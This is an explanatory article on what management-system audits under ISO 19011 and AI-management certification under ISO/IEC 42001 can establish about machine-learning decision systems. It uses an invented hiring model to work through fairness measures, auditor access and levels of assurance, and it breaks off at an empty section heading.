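# Management-system audit standards and machine-learning decision systems: what an algorithmic audit can and cannot establish

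## What a management-system audit is, and what a machine-learning decision system is

A management-system audit checks how an organisation runs itself against a set of requirements. The auditor gathers evidence of what the organisation does and reports how far it meets them. Factories, hospitals, food companies and public offices routinely go through such audits for quality, environmental management, workplace safety or information security. Regulators, development banks and auditing firms have since applied the method to machine-learning decision systems, which are software that has learned from past data to make or shape decisions about people, such as who gets a job interview or a loan.

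The general reference for the method is ISO 19011, *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards bodies such as Britain's BSI. ISO published this fourth edition on 27 May 2026 to replace the 2018 edition, and the two main changes it lists concern remote auditing. Britain has adopted the identical text as BSI's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026).

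ISO 19011 is guidance, worded as what auditors "should" do. No organisation can be certified to it, as ERM CVS, a management-system certifier, tells its clients. The binding requirements for certifiers are in a separate standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1. The journal article *Certification bodies' interpretation and application of the ISO 19011 audit process guidelines* describes ISO 19011 as a basis for those requirements, so it has more influence than its voluntary status suggests.

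### The vocabulary of an audit

A management system, in ISO's sense, consists of the policies, roles and processes by which an organisation sets objectives and pursues them. ISO defines an audit as a "systematic, independent and documented process" for obtaining objective evidence and judging how far the organisation fulfils the audit criteria. Four further terms carry most of the weight:

- Audit criteria are the requirements against which the auditor compares evidence. They can come from a standard, a law, a contract or the organisation's own procedures.
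- Audit evidence consists of records, statements of fact or other information that is relevant to the criteria and that someone can verify.
- An audit finding is the result of comparing evidence with criteria, and it indicates conformity or nonconformity.
- The audit conclusion is the overall result, which the team reaches after considering the audit's objectives and all the findings.

A factory that machines steel shafts, for example, runs a quality management system under ISO 9001, the quality standard whose current edition ISO (2026) launched on 16 September. Its own procedure requires staff to recalibrate every inspection gauge at least once a year. That procedure is the criterion. The auditor picks 20 of the 160 gauges on the register and asks for their calibration certificates. Eighteen certificates are in date, but the other two are fifteen months old, and both gauges are in use on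 the line that morning. The evidence consists of the certificates, the register and the auditor's note of what was on the line. The auditor compares this evidence with the procedure and reports a finding of nonconformity.

The Auditor Online, in *Writing Nonconformities*, recommends writing up such a finding in two parts, what the company committed to and the evidence that it failed to do so. The team draws its conclusion later, after weighing the gauges along with everything else. It might conclude that the quality system works on the whole but that the factory has no reliable way of recalling gauges when they are due for calibration. Such findings are common, and calibration ranked fourth for nonconformities when the certifier PJR reviewed its results in 2018 (PJR, 2021). The finding about the gauges does not establish whether any shaft left the factory with the wrong diameter, because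 an overdue gauge may still be accurate.

### Principles and sequence

ISO rests its guidance on seven principles, which should allow auditors who work independently of one another to reach similar conclusions in similar circumstances:

- Integrity: auditors work honestly and impartially, and take on only what they are competent to do.
- Fair presentation: they report truthfully and accurately, including serious obstacles and any disagreement with the auditee that they could not resolve.
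- Due professional care: they apply diligence and reasoned judgement, whatever the importance of the task.
- Confidentiality: they protect what they learn and do not misuse it.
- Independence: they stand apart from the activity under audit wherever practicable, and base findings only on the evidence.
- Evidence-based approach: they rely on verifiable evidence, which they draw from samples because time and resources are finite.
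- Risk-based approach: they concentrate on matters that are significant for the audit client, the party that asked for the audit, and for the objectives of the audit programme.

ISO wrote these with organisations in mind, and how well they fit an algorithm is a separate matter.

Audits follow much the same sequence in every field. A draft of the current edition of ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2025) describes the steps. The team leader first contacts the auditee, confirms the authority to carry out the audit, settles access and confidentiality, and checks that there is enough information, cooperation and time to make the audit feasible. The team then reads the auditee's documents, plans the work around the main risks and decides how to sample.

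The team then collects information, mainly through interviews, observation and document review, and verifies it as far as practicable. Only information that can be verified to some degree counts as evidence. When the degree of verification is low, the auditor must judge how far to rely on the information. Next the team generates findings. It may grade nonconformities, for example as minor or major, and it reviews them with the auditee to confirm that the evidence is accurate.

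The audit team agrees on its conclusions before the closing meeting. At the meeting, it should tell the auditee that the evidence was a sample and may not fully represent how well the processes work. The report should include the same warning, along with the criteria, the findings and a statement of how far the auditee has fulfilled the criteria. In the follow-up, the auditee usually decides on corrective actions and carries them out, and someone then verifies that they were complete and effective, sometimes only at the next audit. Unless the law requires disclosure, the audit team should not give the report to anyone but the parties to the audit without the client's explicit approval.

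ISO also classifies audits by the auditor's relation to the organisation. An organisation conducts a first-party, or internal, audit itself or has someone conduct it on its behalf. A consultancy that the factory hires to check the factory's gauges is therefore performing a first-party audit. In a second-party audit, a customer or other interested party audits the organisation, as when the carmaker that buys the shafts sends inspectors to the factory. Independent bodies, including regulators and certifiers, conduct third-party audits. Certification is the third party's written statement that the organisation meets specified requirements. ISO 19011 mainly covers first- and second-party audits, though ISO says it can also be useful for third-party audits.

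### A hiring system and its parts

A machine-learning decision system is a trained model together with the thresholds, software and people that turn its outputs into decisions. For example, an employer that receives 50,000 job applications a year might use a model to score each one from 0 to 100, then interview the applicants who score above 70.

The model is the part that learned from data. During training, an algorithm adjusted the model's internal values, called parameters, until its scores fitted a set of past applications whose outcomes the employer knew, for instance which applicants had been good hires. No one wrote the scoring rule by hand, and an engineer who reads the parameters will not easily find one. Someone at the employer chose the threshold of 70. Raising it to 75 changes who gets an interview even though the model stays the same. The surrounding software takes in the application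 form, extracts dates and job titles from the CV, passes them to the model and records the result. The human reviewer is a recruiter who looks at some or all of the results and can overrule them.

It helps to distinguish these parts because any of them can cause the same complaint. Suppose that applicants with foreign degrees seldom reach an interview. The model may have learned to score them low. The threshold may be just above the range where most of them score. The software may fail to read the names of foreign universities. The recruiter may be removing these applicants from the list. An auditor who tested only the model would miss the software fault and the recruiter's decisions.

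### Measures of fairness

Common fairness measures compare what happens to groups of applicants. In the invented figures below, 30,000 applicants belong to group A and 20,000 to group B. An applicant is "qualified" if they would do the job well, and in each group one applicant in five is qualified.

| | Group A | Group B | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 30,000 | 20,000 | 50,000 |
| Qualified applicants | 6,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
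| Passed to interview | 6,000 | 3,000 | 9,000 |
| Qualified and passed | 4,200 | 1,800 | 6,000 |
| Unqualified and passed | 1,800 | 1,200 | 3,000 |
| Selection rate | 20% | 15% | 18% |
| False positive rate | 7.5% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| False negative rate | 30% | 55% | 40% |

The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision, here an interview. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group, so for group B it is 15% ÷ 20% = 0.75. A ratio of 1 would mean both groups are selected for interview at the same rate.

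The other two measures are error rates. The false positive rate is the share of unqualified applicants whom the system passes. In group B it passes 1,200 of 16,000, or 7.5%, and the rate is the same in group A. The false negative rate is the share of qualified applicants whom the system rejects. In group B it rejects 2,200 of 4,000, or 55%, compared with 30% in group A. A qualified applicant from group B is therefore almost twice as likely to be rejected as a qualified applicant from group A.

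An auditor could not have discovered this from the impact ratio alone. A system that made no mistakes would also produce a ratio of 0.75 if 20% of group A and 15% of group B were qualified. An auditor who reports a single measure has therefore chosen which kind of unfairness to look for. When groups differ in their share of qualified applicants, an imperfect system generally cannot equalise all the measures at once.

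The measures also require different data. An auditor can calculate selection rates and impact ratios from each applicant's group and the decision. Error rates require ground truth, the correct answer against which to check a decision, and the employer does not have it. The employer learns how well people do the job only by hiring them, so it has no such information about the 41,000 applicants the system rejected. This makes the rows for qualified applicants hard to fill in from actual records.

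### Safety and access

ISO defines 27 terms for auditors, including "risk" but not "safe". An auditor cannot check the word "safe" against evidence unless the claim is more specific. For a decision system, a usable safety claim is that the system's decisions and failures cause no more than a stated amount of a stated harm under stated conditions of use. In a hospital, the harm might be that the system sends an emergency case to the back of the queue. In the hiring example, a software update might cause every CV in a certain file format to be read as blank and scored zero. If both groups use that format equally often, the impact ratio may barely change even though thousands of people lose their chance of an interview. Safety and fairness therefore need separate criteria.

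How much an auditor can learn about a system depends on their access to it. With black-box access, the auditor can submit inputs and see outputs, but cannot see the model, its code or its training data. The auditor can, for example, submit two job applications that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the scores. An auditor who sees only "interview" or "reject" learns less from each test than one who sees the score.

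Fuller access can also include the parameters and code, the training data, the threshold settings, the logs of past decisions and the people who built the system. With it the auditor could discover, for example, that the "good hires" in the training data were just those whom a few former managers had liked, or that the version under test is not the version in use. An auditor who only interviews staff and reads policies may not have had even black-box access to the model.

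### Claims about a process and claims about decisions

The employer can make two different kinds of claim about its hiring system. One is that it follows a process, for example that every quarter a named manager compares selection rates between groups and investigates if the impact ratio falls below a set level. The other is that the system's decisions have a property, for example that qualified applicants from both groups faced about the same risk of rejection last year. Minutes, investigation records and an interview with the manager provide direct evidence about the process claim. Checking the property claim requires evidence about the decisions themselves and, in this example, ground truth about which applicants were qualified.

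Either claim can be true without the other. The employer in the table could hold every review on time and still reject 55% of the qualified applicants in group B, because its reviews cover only selection rates. An employer that holds no reviews might happen to have a system that treats both groups alike.

Standards bodies make the same distinction for ordinary goods. The final draft of the current ISO 9001, ISO's *Quality management systems* (2026), describes its management-system requirements as "complementary to requirements for products and services", meaning that they do not replace them. ISO also issued a joint statement on food-safety certification with the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), the association of the bodies that vet certifiers. That statement, *Expected outcomes for certification to ISO 22000*, explains more directly that the certificate covers a company's management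 system and not its products, and that a certified company may still have to recall food.

But they do expect a good process to lead to good products. According to IAF and ISO's *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001*, customers should be able to expect that a certified organisation "consistently provides products that meet customer and applicable statutory and regulatory requirements". IAF's *Expected outcomes of management systems certification* (2019) announced a replacement for that statement, which also covers what an organisation should not expect from certification.

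In the shaft factory, anyone can test the expectation by measuring some shafts. ISO notes the term "special process" for a process whose output nobody can readily or economically validate. The hiring system fits that description with respect to its error rates. Records of quarterly reviews will often be the easiest evidence to collect about the system, but they only support claims about the process. An auditor who takes them as proof that the decisions are fair is drawing an unsupported conclusion.

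## How far the general audit guidelines fit an algorithm

ISO wrote the ISO 19011 guidelines for auditing management systems, but the scope clause lets auditors apply them to "other types of audits" if they give special consideration to the competence needed and the objectives to be achieved. The draft ISO circulated in 2025 mentioned only competence. The clause does not explain what special consideration involves, so an auditor of a hiring model has to work that out.

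The competence requirement is the easier part to apply to an algorithm. In the shaft factory, the auditor needed to read a calibration certificate and recognise a gauge. In the hiring example, someone on the team must be able to tell whether the employer calculated its selection rates on the right set of applicants, and whether the model under test is the one in use. ISO allows a team to bring in a technical expert, who supplies specialist knowledge but does not act as an auditor. But if the auditors cannot follow the expert's explanation, they are taking the expert's word for the finding. ISO/IEC 42006 contains competence rules for those who certify AI management systems.

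The objectives matter more because they determine what evidence the auditor needs. An auditor can follow ISO 19011 as it stands to check whether the employer holds its quarterly reviews, but needs evidence about decisions to check whether the model treats two groups alike. Under ISO's vocabulary, objective evidence may come from measurement or testing as well as from observation, so an auditor who runs 5,000 invented applications through the model is collecting objective evidence.

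The 2026 edition covers AI mainly as a tool for auditors. Quality Austria's *Making Audits Fit for the Future* (2026) lists AI-supported procedures among the digital methods in the new edition. *Remote Audits, AI, and Risk Take Center Stage in ISO 19011:2026* (2026), from the food-safety certifier FSNS, says that auditors who use AI tools should understand the tools' limitations and possible biases, how reliable the output is, and how it could affect their conclusions. These would be good questions to ask the employer about its hiring model, but in FSNS's account they concern the auditor's own software.

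### The Inter-American Development Bank's guide

*Algorithmic Audit for Decision-Making or Decision Support Systems* (Aránguiz Villagrán, 2022) takes its definition of an audit from the 2018 edition of ISO 19011 and applies it to automated decisions. The object of the audit becomes the system, how its developers built it, and its effects on accuracy, fairness, privacy and security. The Inter-American Development Bank published the guide for policymakers and project leaders in Latin America and the Caribbean.

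Much of the advice is about making an audit possible. A public agency that buys a system should write audit rights into the contract, with no limit on the number of audits, and require access to the source code and to documents on design, training and implementation. The auditor needs an account of who governs the system and profiles of both the data and the model. The agency may hand over the training data, anonymised where necessary, so that the auditor can repeat the training.

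Aránguiz Villagrán is also more specific than ISO about competence. The audit team needs expertise in the particular technology, knowledge of the field where it is used and a firm grasp of ethical principles. Someone without expertise in the technology can judge little about whether the system complies.

The effort should match how critical the system is, which depends on its role and its risk. To judge the risk, the agency considers how often the system errs, how badly an error hurts people, and whether errors fall more heavily on some groups. If a system is very inaccurate and directly affects people's wellbeing, the agency should consider not deploying it.

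The audit itself has six stages: defining the scope, mapping the people involved, collecting documents, testing, analysing the results and post-audit work. Aránguiz Villagrán credits this sequence to Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), who name the first five stages in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. Most of them worked at Google, and they designed the framework for a company's own auditors to use before a product launch.

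Raji and colleagues illustrate it with an invented photo booth whose camera fires when a model detects a smile:

- In scoping, the auditors review the intended use and ask who could be harmed. They interact with the system as little as possible.
- In mapping, they identify who built what, interview the engineers and begin a failure modes and effects analysis. This is a systematic list of foreseeable failures, which engineers use in aerospace and medicine. One likely failure is that the booth ignores people who smile differently, such as some autistic people.
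- In artifact collection, they check that the development documents exist. A datasheet describing the training photos reveals that more than three-quarters of the people in them are 45 or younger.
- In testing, they feed the model inputs designed to provoke the failures on the list, then rate each risk by likelihood and severity.
- In reflection, they compare the results with the company's ethical principles and agree on remedies with the engineers, such as retraining the model on more varied photos.

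Raji and colleagues suggest that an audit of a second hypothetical product, which screens families for child abuse, could end with the company cancelling the project.

This framework is hard to transfer from a company's own staff to auditors of public systems because Raji and colleagues assume that auditors have direct access to the engineers and their files. Aránguiz Villagrán describes third-party auditors as outsiders who evaluate a system "based exclusively on its results", so they could not carry out the document stage. ISO's use of "third-party" does not depend on access, and a third-party certifier normally reads internal records. Anyone told that a system has passed a "third-party audit" therefore needs to ask what the auditor had access to.

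### Assumptions about the auditor and the system

Aránguiz Villagrán sets out the assumptions behind an algorithmic audit: the auditor had no part in developing the system, the developer can supply adequate information, the auditor understands the system correctly, and the system behaves in use as it did under audit.

In the hiring example, the assumption about information fails even if the employer cooperates fully, because the employer does not know how the applicants it rejected would have performed in the job.

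The assumption of stable behaviour is also weak. A calibration certificate can cover a gauge for a year because gauges usually drift slowly. But the employer can raise the threshold from 70 to 75 as soon as the audit ends, and the supplier may retrain the model. A new advertising campaign may bring in a different mix of applicants, which can change the error rates even if the software stays the same. Aránguiz Villagrán accepts that performance varies with context and data, and recommends periodic audits for this reason. Periodic audits limit how long a changed system can run unexamined, but the system can still change between them. An employer could also require a new test whenever the model version or threshold changes.

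Timing can also make an audit less useful. Aránguiz Villagrán warns against premature audits, done before important parts of the system are running or before anyone can assess the damage. Late audits can prevent future harm but cannot undo harm already done. Sporadic audits miss effects that appear only after the first few months. Aránguiz Villagrán recommends auditing at the end of a pilot. A government that wants to rate families' socioeconomic risk, for example, would try the system in one small city and audit it before extending it to a region.

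Aránguiz Villagrán wants a verdict of compliant or non-compliant wherever possible, because a scale creates grey areas that weaken confidence in the audit. ISO's findings of conformity and nonconformity are also binary. This works well for a question such as whether the manager held the July review, but less well for a quantity. If the required impact ratio is 0.8, ratios of 0.79 and 0.20 both fail while 0.81 passes, and in a small sample chance alone could move a system across the threshold. Reporting the measured value with the verdict would remove most of this objection. Aránguiz Villagrán also grades problems in the follow-up as extremely urgent, extremely important or recommended for revision.

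The guide's most damaging concession is that technical audits of "black box" systems, whose inner workings nobody can understand at reasonable cost, can only evaluate whether the developers took the necessary precautions. Aránguiz Villagrán reaches this conclusion because it may be impossible to explain an error in such a system. Every audit of a neural network would then be an audit of a process. The concession also conflicts with an earlier passage in the guide, which presents audits as a way to "guarantee that decisions are correct".

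The concession is broader than it needs to be. An auditor who cannot explain why the model scored an applicant at 64 can still count how many applicants from each group reached an interview, and can submit pairs of applications that differ in one detail. Aránguiz Villagrán's own testing stage includes simulating faults and searching for vulnerabilities. With an opaque model, the auditor loses the explanation, and with it a good reason to expect that untested cases will turn out like the tested ones.

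### ISO's principles applied to the hiring model

The principles of integrity, fair presentation and confidentiality apply unchanged to an audit of the hiring model. An auditor who has never worked with machine learning should decline the job, just as an auditor who knows nothing about food hygiene should decline to audit a dairy. If the model's supplier refuses access to the code, the auditor should report this as a significant obstacle. The CVs and the supplier's trade secrets need the same protection as any other client's records.

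Who may read the report is more contentious. ISO's default limits it to the parties to the audit. Aránguiz Villagrán argues that evidence of discrimination in a public system should not count as confidential, because the people affected need it to defend themselves. Auditors can respect confidentiality under either rule, so lawmakers and audit clients have to decide which one applies.

The risk-based approach needs a small adjustment. The audit client's concerns guide it, and the client is the employer, so auditors consider rejected applicants only if the objectives of the audit programme mention them.

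Evidence, independence and due care need new content:

**Evidence.** ISO requires evidence to be verifiable. Two auditors will read the same date on a calibration certificate, but if they test the hiring model a week apart, they may get different scores because the supplier updated it in between. Verifying a test result therefore requires a record of the model version, the threshold, the software settings and the exact inputs. The auditor also has to decide which applications to sample, which is harder than picking gauges from a register.

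**Independence.** ISO asks auditors to be independent of the activity they audit wherever practicable, but a decision system involves many activities. A consultant who had no part in developing the model may still have advised the employer on the threshold or sold it a tool for reducing bias. That consultant meets Aránguiz Villagrán's condition but would still be assessing their own work. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that employees who audit their own company's model share an interest with the teams they audit, and that their audits could become a way to manage the company's reputation. Auditors paid by the organization they audit have a conflict of interest in any field, and researchers have measured its effects in other industries.

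Under the 2018 edition of the guidelines, auditors were to take care according to the importance of the task. ISO now asks for due care regardless of importance. Under either wording, the auditor needs to know what a careful colleague would do. Quality auditors can draw on decades of practice, but no comparable custom settles whether a careful auditor of a hiring model may test only one fairness measure or accept the supplier's own calculations.

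### Where the criteria are missing

ISO defines a requirement as a need or expectation that is stated, implied by custom or obligatory. By that definition, fairness in hiring may already be a requirement, since most people expect it. But "fair", like "safe", is too vague to check until someone specifies the decision, the groups, the measure, the period and the acceptable limit.

These choices can determine the result. The table below applies three possible criteria to last year's figures from the hiring example. The limits are invented, but an employer could defend any of them.

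| Possible criterion | Group A | Group B | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio of at least 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.75 | Nonconformity |
| False positive rates within 2 percentage points | 7.5% | 7.5% | Conformity |
| False negative rates within 10 percentage points | 30% | 55% | Nonconformity |

If the employer lowered the required impact ratio to 0.7, the first finding would also become conformity, although no applicant's result would change.

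Raji and colleagues ran into this problem at the end of their framework. If auditors find that a model performs unequally across groups, the engineers will want to know how close to parity is close enough, and Raji and colleagues offer no figure. In safety engineering, they point out, a threshold usually separates tolerable risks from intolerable ones. For critical aerospace systems, the maximum is one failure in a billion hours of use. They think ethics could develop similar thresholds, and until then they would have auditors use the company's own AI principles. A company can then pass the audit by adopting principles that are easy to meet.

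Aránguiz Villagrán's guide unintentionally gives an example of a judgment made without an audit criterion. COMPAS is a program that scores defendants for US courts by their risk of committing another crime. The guide reports an evaluation of 16,000 cases that put the program's accuracy near 71%. Aránguiz Villagrán considers this far from ideal for a justice system but does not say what accuracy would be enough, so in ISO's terms the judgment is an opinion about evidence and not yet an audit finding.

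The gap extends beyond these two frameworks. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) describes a lack of harmonised metrics and procedures for AI audits, and finds that existing frameworks disagree on scope, measures and method. The European Commission has called for harmonised standards to support the EU's AI Act. Standards can set definitions and methods of calculation, but some choices will still depend on values, and an auditor who makes those choices alone is also setting the criteria for the audit. For example, Raji and colleagues point out that nobody can decide whether false positives are worse than false negatives without saying what they value.

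### Machine learning in an ordinary quality audit

Some auditors meet these systems without setting out to audit an algorithm. An auditor who visits a company to check its quality management may find that a model now does work that staff used to do. ISO 9001 Auditing Practices Group's *Auditing Digital Processes* (2020), published under the names of ISO and IAF, includes a short case on machine learning. It advises the auditor to collect objective evidence on five questions:

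1. What method or model does the organisation use?
2. How did the organisation adapt it to the particular application?
3. How did it train the model?
4. How did it verify or validate the model's performance?
5. When should the model hand control to a human operator, and how reliable is the handover?

For digital processes in general, the ISO 9001 Auditing Practices Group also suggests asking who has authority to change the model, where it has failed to match reality and what happens if it fails. The auditor should put such questions to the people responsible for the algorithm and its decision criteria, who are usually not the people operating it.

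This approach fits into an audit that many companies already undergo, and it could expose faults in the hiring system. For example, the employer might have no record of validation, or several managers might be able to change the threshold without telling one another. But none of the five questions concerns differences between groups of people, and the group sets no minimum performance for a model.

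For software that reorders stock automatically, the same paper recommends a better check, which is to ask whether any customer orders were late because an item had run out. A late order leaves a record, so the auditor can compare the software's decisions with their results. But when the hiring model rejects a good applicant, the employer has no record of the mistake.

### The model from financial assurance

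Accountants, by contrast, start with specific claims. When a company publishes its accounts, it makes claims about its money, which accountants call management assertions. The auditor gathers evidence and gives an opinion on whether the accounts are free of material misstatement, meaning errors large enough to affect readers' decisions.

Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, adapted this approach to algorithms. They work for BABL AI, which sells such audits, and acknowledge that wider adoption of auditing is in their business interest. In their "criterion audit", an independent outside auditor determines whether a system meets a public list of criteria derived from a law or standard. The auditor first learns how the system works. The auditee submits evidence for each criterion, and the auditor checks that the evidence is true,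 for example by watching staff repeat a calculation. The auditor then publishes a report with the result for each criterion, and the system receives a certificate with the overall outcome.

Lam and colleagues call this indirect verification, because the auditee tests the system and the auditor judges the tests. In direct assessment, the auditor tests the system. They argue that indirect verification is more efficient and also protects independence, since auditors who run their own tests lack the distance to judge how rigorous those tests were. But they concede that direct assessment may be a better safeguard against rubber-stamping. Under indirect verification, the auditee chooses the data and the method, so the auditor must spot what the auditee left out.

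Their worked example is New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. The law demands little more than a calculation of impact ratios. Lam and colleagues added criteria on governance and risk assessment because they doubted that the calculation could be trusted without them. Their detailed criteria include these:

- The employer must justify its dataset, its definition of a positive outcome and any threshold.
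- For any group with an impact ratio below 0.8, it must justify why the group is at a disadvantage.
- It must report the uncertainty in the ratios and use a specified statistical test on the difference in selection rates.
- A named committee or person must be accountable for bias risks and have influence over changes to the product.
- The employer must have assessed the risks from the viewpoint of several affected groups within the past year.

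This is far more definite than asking whether a system is fair. In the hiring example, the auditor would find an impact ratio of 0.75 for group B. The gap in selection rates is about 14 times its standard error, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The criterion would then require the employer to justify the disadvantage, but not to raise the ratio. The criteria also do not cover error rates among qualified applicants, so the audit could miss group B's false negative rate of 55%.

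### How much assurance

Lam and colleagues want the audit report to state whether the auditor offers limited or reasonable assurance, which are accountants' terms for two levels of confidence short of certainty. To give reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers more evidence and states a positive opinion, such as "in our opinion, the employer calculated the impact ratios correctly in all material respects". Limited assurance requires less work, and the auditor states only that they found nothing to suggest that the ratios are materially wrong.

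For limited assurance on the hiring figures, an auditor might interview the data team and check that the totals are plausible. For reasonable assurance, the auditor might recalculate the ratios from the decision logs and trace a sample of applications back to the original forms. The auditor must also decide which errors are material. Reporting a ratio of 0.79 as 0.81 would be material because it would put the employer above a 0.8 threshold, while reporting 0.75 as 0.76 probably changes nothing.

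The level of assurance applies only to the claim in question. Reasonable assurance that a hiring system's impact ratio is 0.75 is strong evidence about the ratio, but it does not establish whether the system is fair. A reader who sees "reasonable assurance" on a certificate could easily miss this limit.

### The case for each model

An auditor who follows ISO 19011 is well placed to find out why something went wrong and whether the organisation is likely to correct it. For example, the auditor may find that nobody monitored the model after launch, or that the responsible manager had no power to stop it. The follow-up gives the auditor a reason to return and check the correction. The method can also be applied to a new technology before a new law is passed. Its weakness is that the organisation's own procedures can serve as the audit criteria, so an employer with undemanding procedures and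 tidy records can conform while still making poor decisions.

The assurance model gives outsiders a clearer result, because they can read the criteria, compare auditors' reports and hold the employer to a specific claim. However, the value of that result depends on the quality of the criteria. Lam and colleagues note that the New York law does not require a tool to pass its audit, only that the employer have a recent audit and publish a summary. They also report that companies can shop for a lenient auditor, and that an auditing firm puts its business at risk if it adopts stricter independence rules than the law requires. Financial auditors are subject to licensing, liability and oversight that algorithm auditors mostly lack.

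Mökander (2023) warns in *Auditing of AI* that the analogy with financial auditing is useful only up to a point, because it can carry assumptions from one field into another. Mökander distinguishes audits of a system's outputs from audits of the provider's governance, and argues that an effective procedure needs both.

Lam and colleagues give an example of how a risk assessment can inform the check of impact ratios. The assessment shows that recruiters mostly contact the candidates on the first page of a hiring tool's results. The auditor who reads this should tell the colleague checking the ratios. Otherwise, the colleague might verify a ratio that is calculated correctly but is based on everyone the tool recommended, which would miss the effect of the page order.

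## What a certified AI management system attests

An organisation can be certified to ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, but not to ISO 19011. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), its counterpart for electrical and electronic technology, published ISO/IEC 42001 in 2023. An AI management system (AIMS) consists of the policies, objectives and processes through which an organisation provides, develops or uses AI. Both a company that sells a hiring model and the employer that buys it can have one.

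### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

Management must adopt an AI policy, set objectives and make particular people responsible for them. The organisation then assesses the risks of its AI systems and their possible effects on individuals and society. It introduces controls over data, development, testing and changes, monitors how well they work, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. The Irish certifier NSAI tells applicants to start with a gap analysis, which compares what they already do with what the standard requires.

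A control is a measure that keeps a risk in check. Annex A of the standard lists 38 of them, on matters such as the quality of training data, the documentation of each system and relations with suppliers. An organisation does not have to adopt them all. It selects controls as follows:

1. It identifies and assesses the risks of its AI systems.
2. It decides how to treat each risk and which controls this requires. It may design its own.
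3. It compares its choices with Annex A to check that it has not overlooked a necessary control.
4. It writes a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and gives reasons for including or excluding those in the annex.

Suppose the supplier of the hiring model identifies a risk that the model will favour one group of applicants. An Annex A control requires an organisation to define and document how it verifies and validates its systems. The supplier decides to test every version and release none with an impact ratio below 0.7. The version the employer uses scored 0.75, so it passed. The supplier has complete records and conforms to its own rule, although the model still rejects 55% of the qualified applicants in group B.

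An auditor could object if the supplier's risk assessment mentioned qualified applicants but no control addressed them. However, ISO/IEC 42001 contains no minimum impact ratio or maximum error rate for the auditor to enforce. The AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* adds that no widely adopted standard fully covers keeping a model's performance consistent through retraining, so the supplier has to set its own rules for that too.

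### What the certificate covers

Certifiers of management systems work under ISO/IEC 17021-1, and those that certify AI management systems also follow ISO/IEC 42006, which ISO published in July 2025. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from the Indian body that vets certifiers, reproduces the main clauses of both.

The first certification audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors read the documents that describe the management system and judge whether the client is ready for stage 2. The compliance-software vendor ISMS.online lists the statement of applicability, the risk and impact assessments, and the results of the internal audit and management review among these documents. In stage 2, the auditors check that the system works and that the client follows its own policies, objectives and procedures. Someone who took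 no part in the audit then decides whether to grant the certificate. The certificate lasts three years, with a surveillance audit at least once in each calendar year between full audits.

ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires auditors to use interviews, observation and document review, and lets them add other methods. They may ask the supplier's staff to run a test while they watch, but they can also complete the audit without submitting any job applications to the model.

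The certificate identifies the client, its sites, the standard, the activities in scope and the version of the statement of applicability. It must also carry a notice that it does not authorise the client to label products, processes or services. The client may not put the certifier's mark on a product or its packaging, or suggest that the certifier has approved the product. According to a note in ISO/IEC 17021-1, a management-system audit "is not a legal compliance audit".

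A certificate's scope can be narrow. According to the AIQI Consortium, the certified "organisation" can be a single department of a larger company, so a certificate for a supplier's research department may not cover the team that maintains the hiring model. The consortium also thinks that a new company may be able to obtain certification before it is fully operational if it can show that its procedures and governance are in place. This view is hard to reconcile with ISO/IEC 42006, which requires auditors to determine whether the client has achieved the objectives of its AI management system.

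### Certification of a product

Certifiers of products, processes and services work under a different standard, ISO/IEC 17065. They evaluate each one directly against requirements written for it. A "process" here is a particular operation, such as a method of hardening steel, and the certificate applies to that operation.

A product scheme for hiring models could, for example, require that false negative rates for any two groups differ by no more than 10 percentage points. The certifier would then need evidence about the model's decisions, and the version in the earlier table would fail because its gap is 25 points. A certifier could still certify the supplier's management system without contradicting that result.

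A product certification scheme can include management-system certification to ISO/IEC 42001 and reuse the certificate to avoid duplicate testing, according to the introduction to ISO's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (ISO/IEC 42006:2025). The product certifier could, for instance, rely on the certificate as evidence that the supplier controls changes to the model, and spend its own time on error rates. The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate alone gives a buyer no evidence about error rates.

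### Who may certify, and under what conditions

ISO/IEC 42006 is stricter about competence than the general guidelines, which leave it largely to judgement. A certifier must set competence requirements for each "technical area", which it can define by type of AI (such as computer vision or language processing), by application (such as fraud detection or healthcare), or by both. A team that audits the hiring supplier might therefore need to know both language processing and recruitment.

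Each auditor must have at least four years' full-time experience in information technology or data protection, including or alongside at least one year related to AI systems. Each also needs at least 24 hours of relevant training and recent experience of auditing management systems. The team as a whole, though not each member, must understand bias and impact assessment, and be able to trace signs of serious harm to people to the responsible part of the management system.

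An auditor who meets the minimum could establish whether the supplier ran the tests it promised, but may need to know much more about statistics and hiring to judge whether those were the right tests. The certifier decides how deep that knowledge must be. During a transition period of up to two years after the standard's year of publication, team leaders can substitute experience of three information-security audits for experience of three AIMS audits.

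Independence rules forbid certifiers from advising their ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. Certifiers also cannot carry out these clients' internal audits, even under another name such as "assessment". They may teach public courses and visit a client beforehand to settle the scope and check readiness. These rules keep certifiers from judging their own advice, but the client still chooses and pays the certifier.

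Certifiers also need insurance, or an equivalent arrangement, that covers personal injury, property damage and financial loss in proportion to the turnover of the clients they audit. According to a note in the standard, "this is not product liability". The cover is for damage from breaches of organisational obligations that result from non-compliance with ISO/IEC 42001 during certification. For example, this rule does not require the certifier to have insured the hiring model against wrongly rejecting a thousand people, and the courts would decide separately who was liable for that failure.

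Before the audit, the certifier must ask whether the client intends to withhold any relevant information as confidential or sensitive. The clause, as NABCB reproduces it, gives access to source code and raw data as examples. If the certifier decides it can't audit the management system adequately without that information, the audit must wait until the client grants access. A company can therefore be certified even if nobody outside it saw the code or the training data during the audit. This may not matter for a claim about quarterly reviews, but an auditor who hasn't seen the training data can't check it for bias.

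### How long the audit takes

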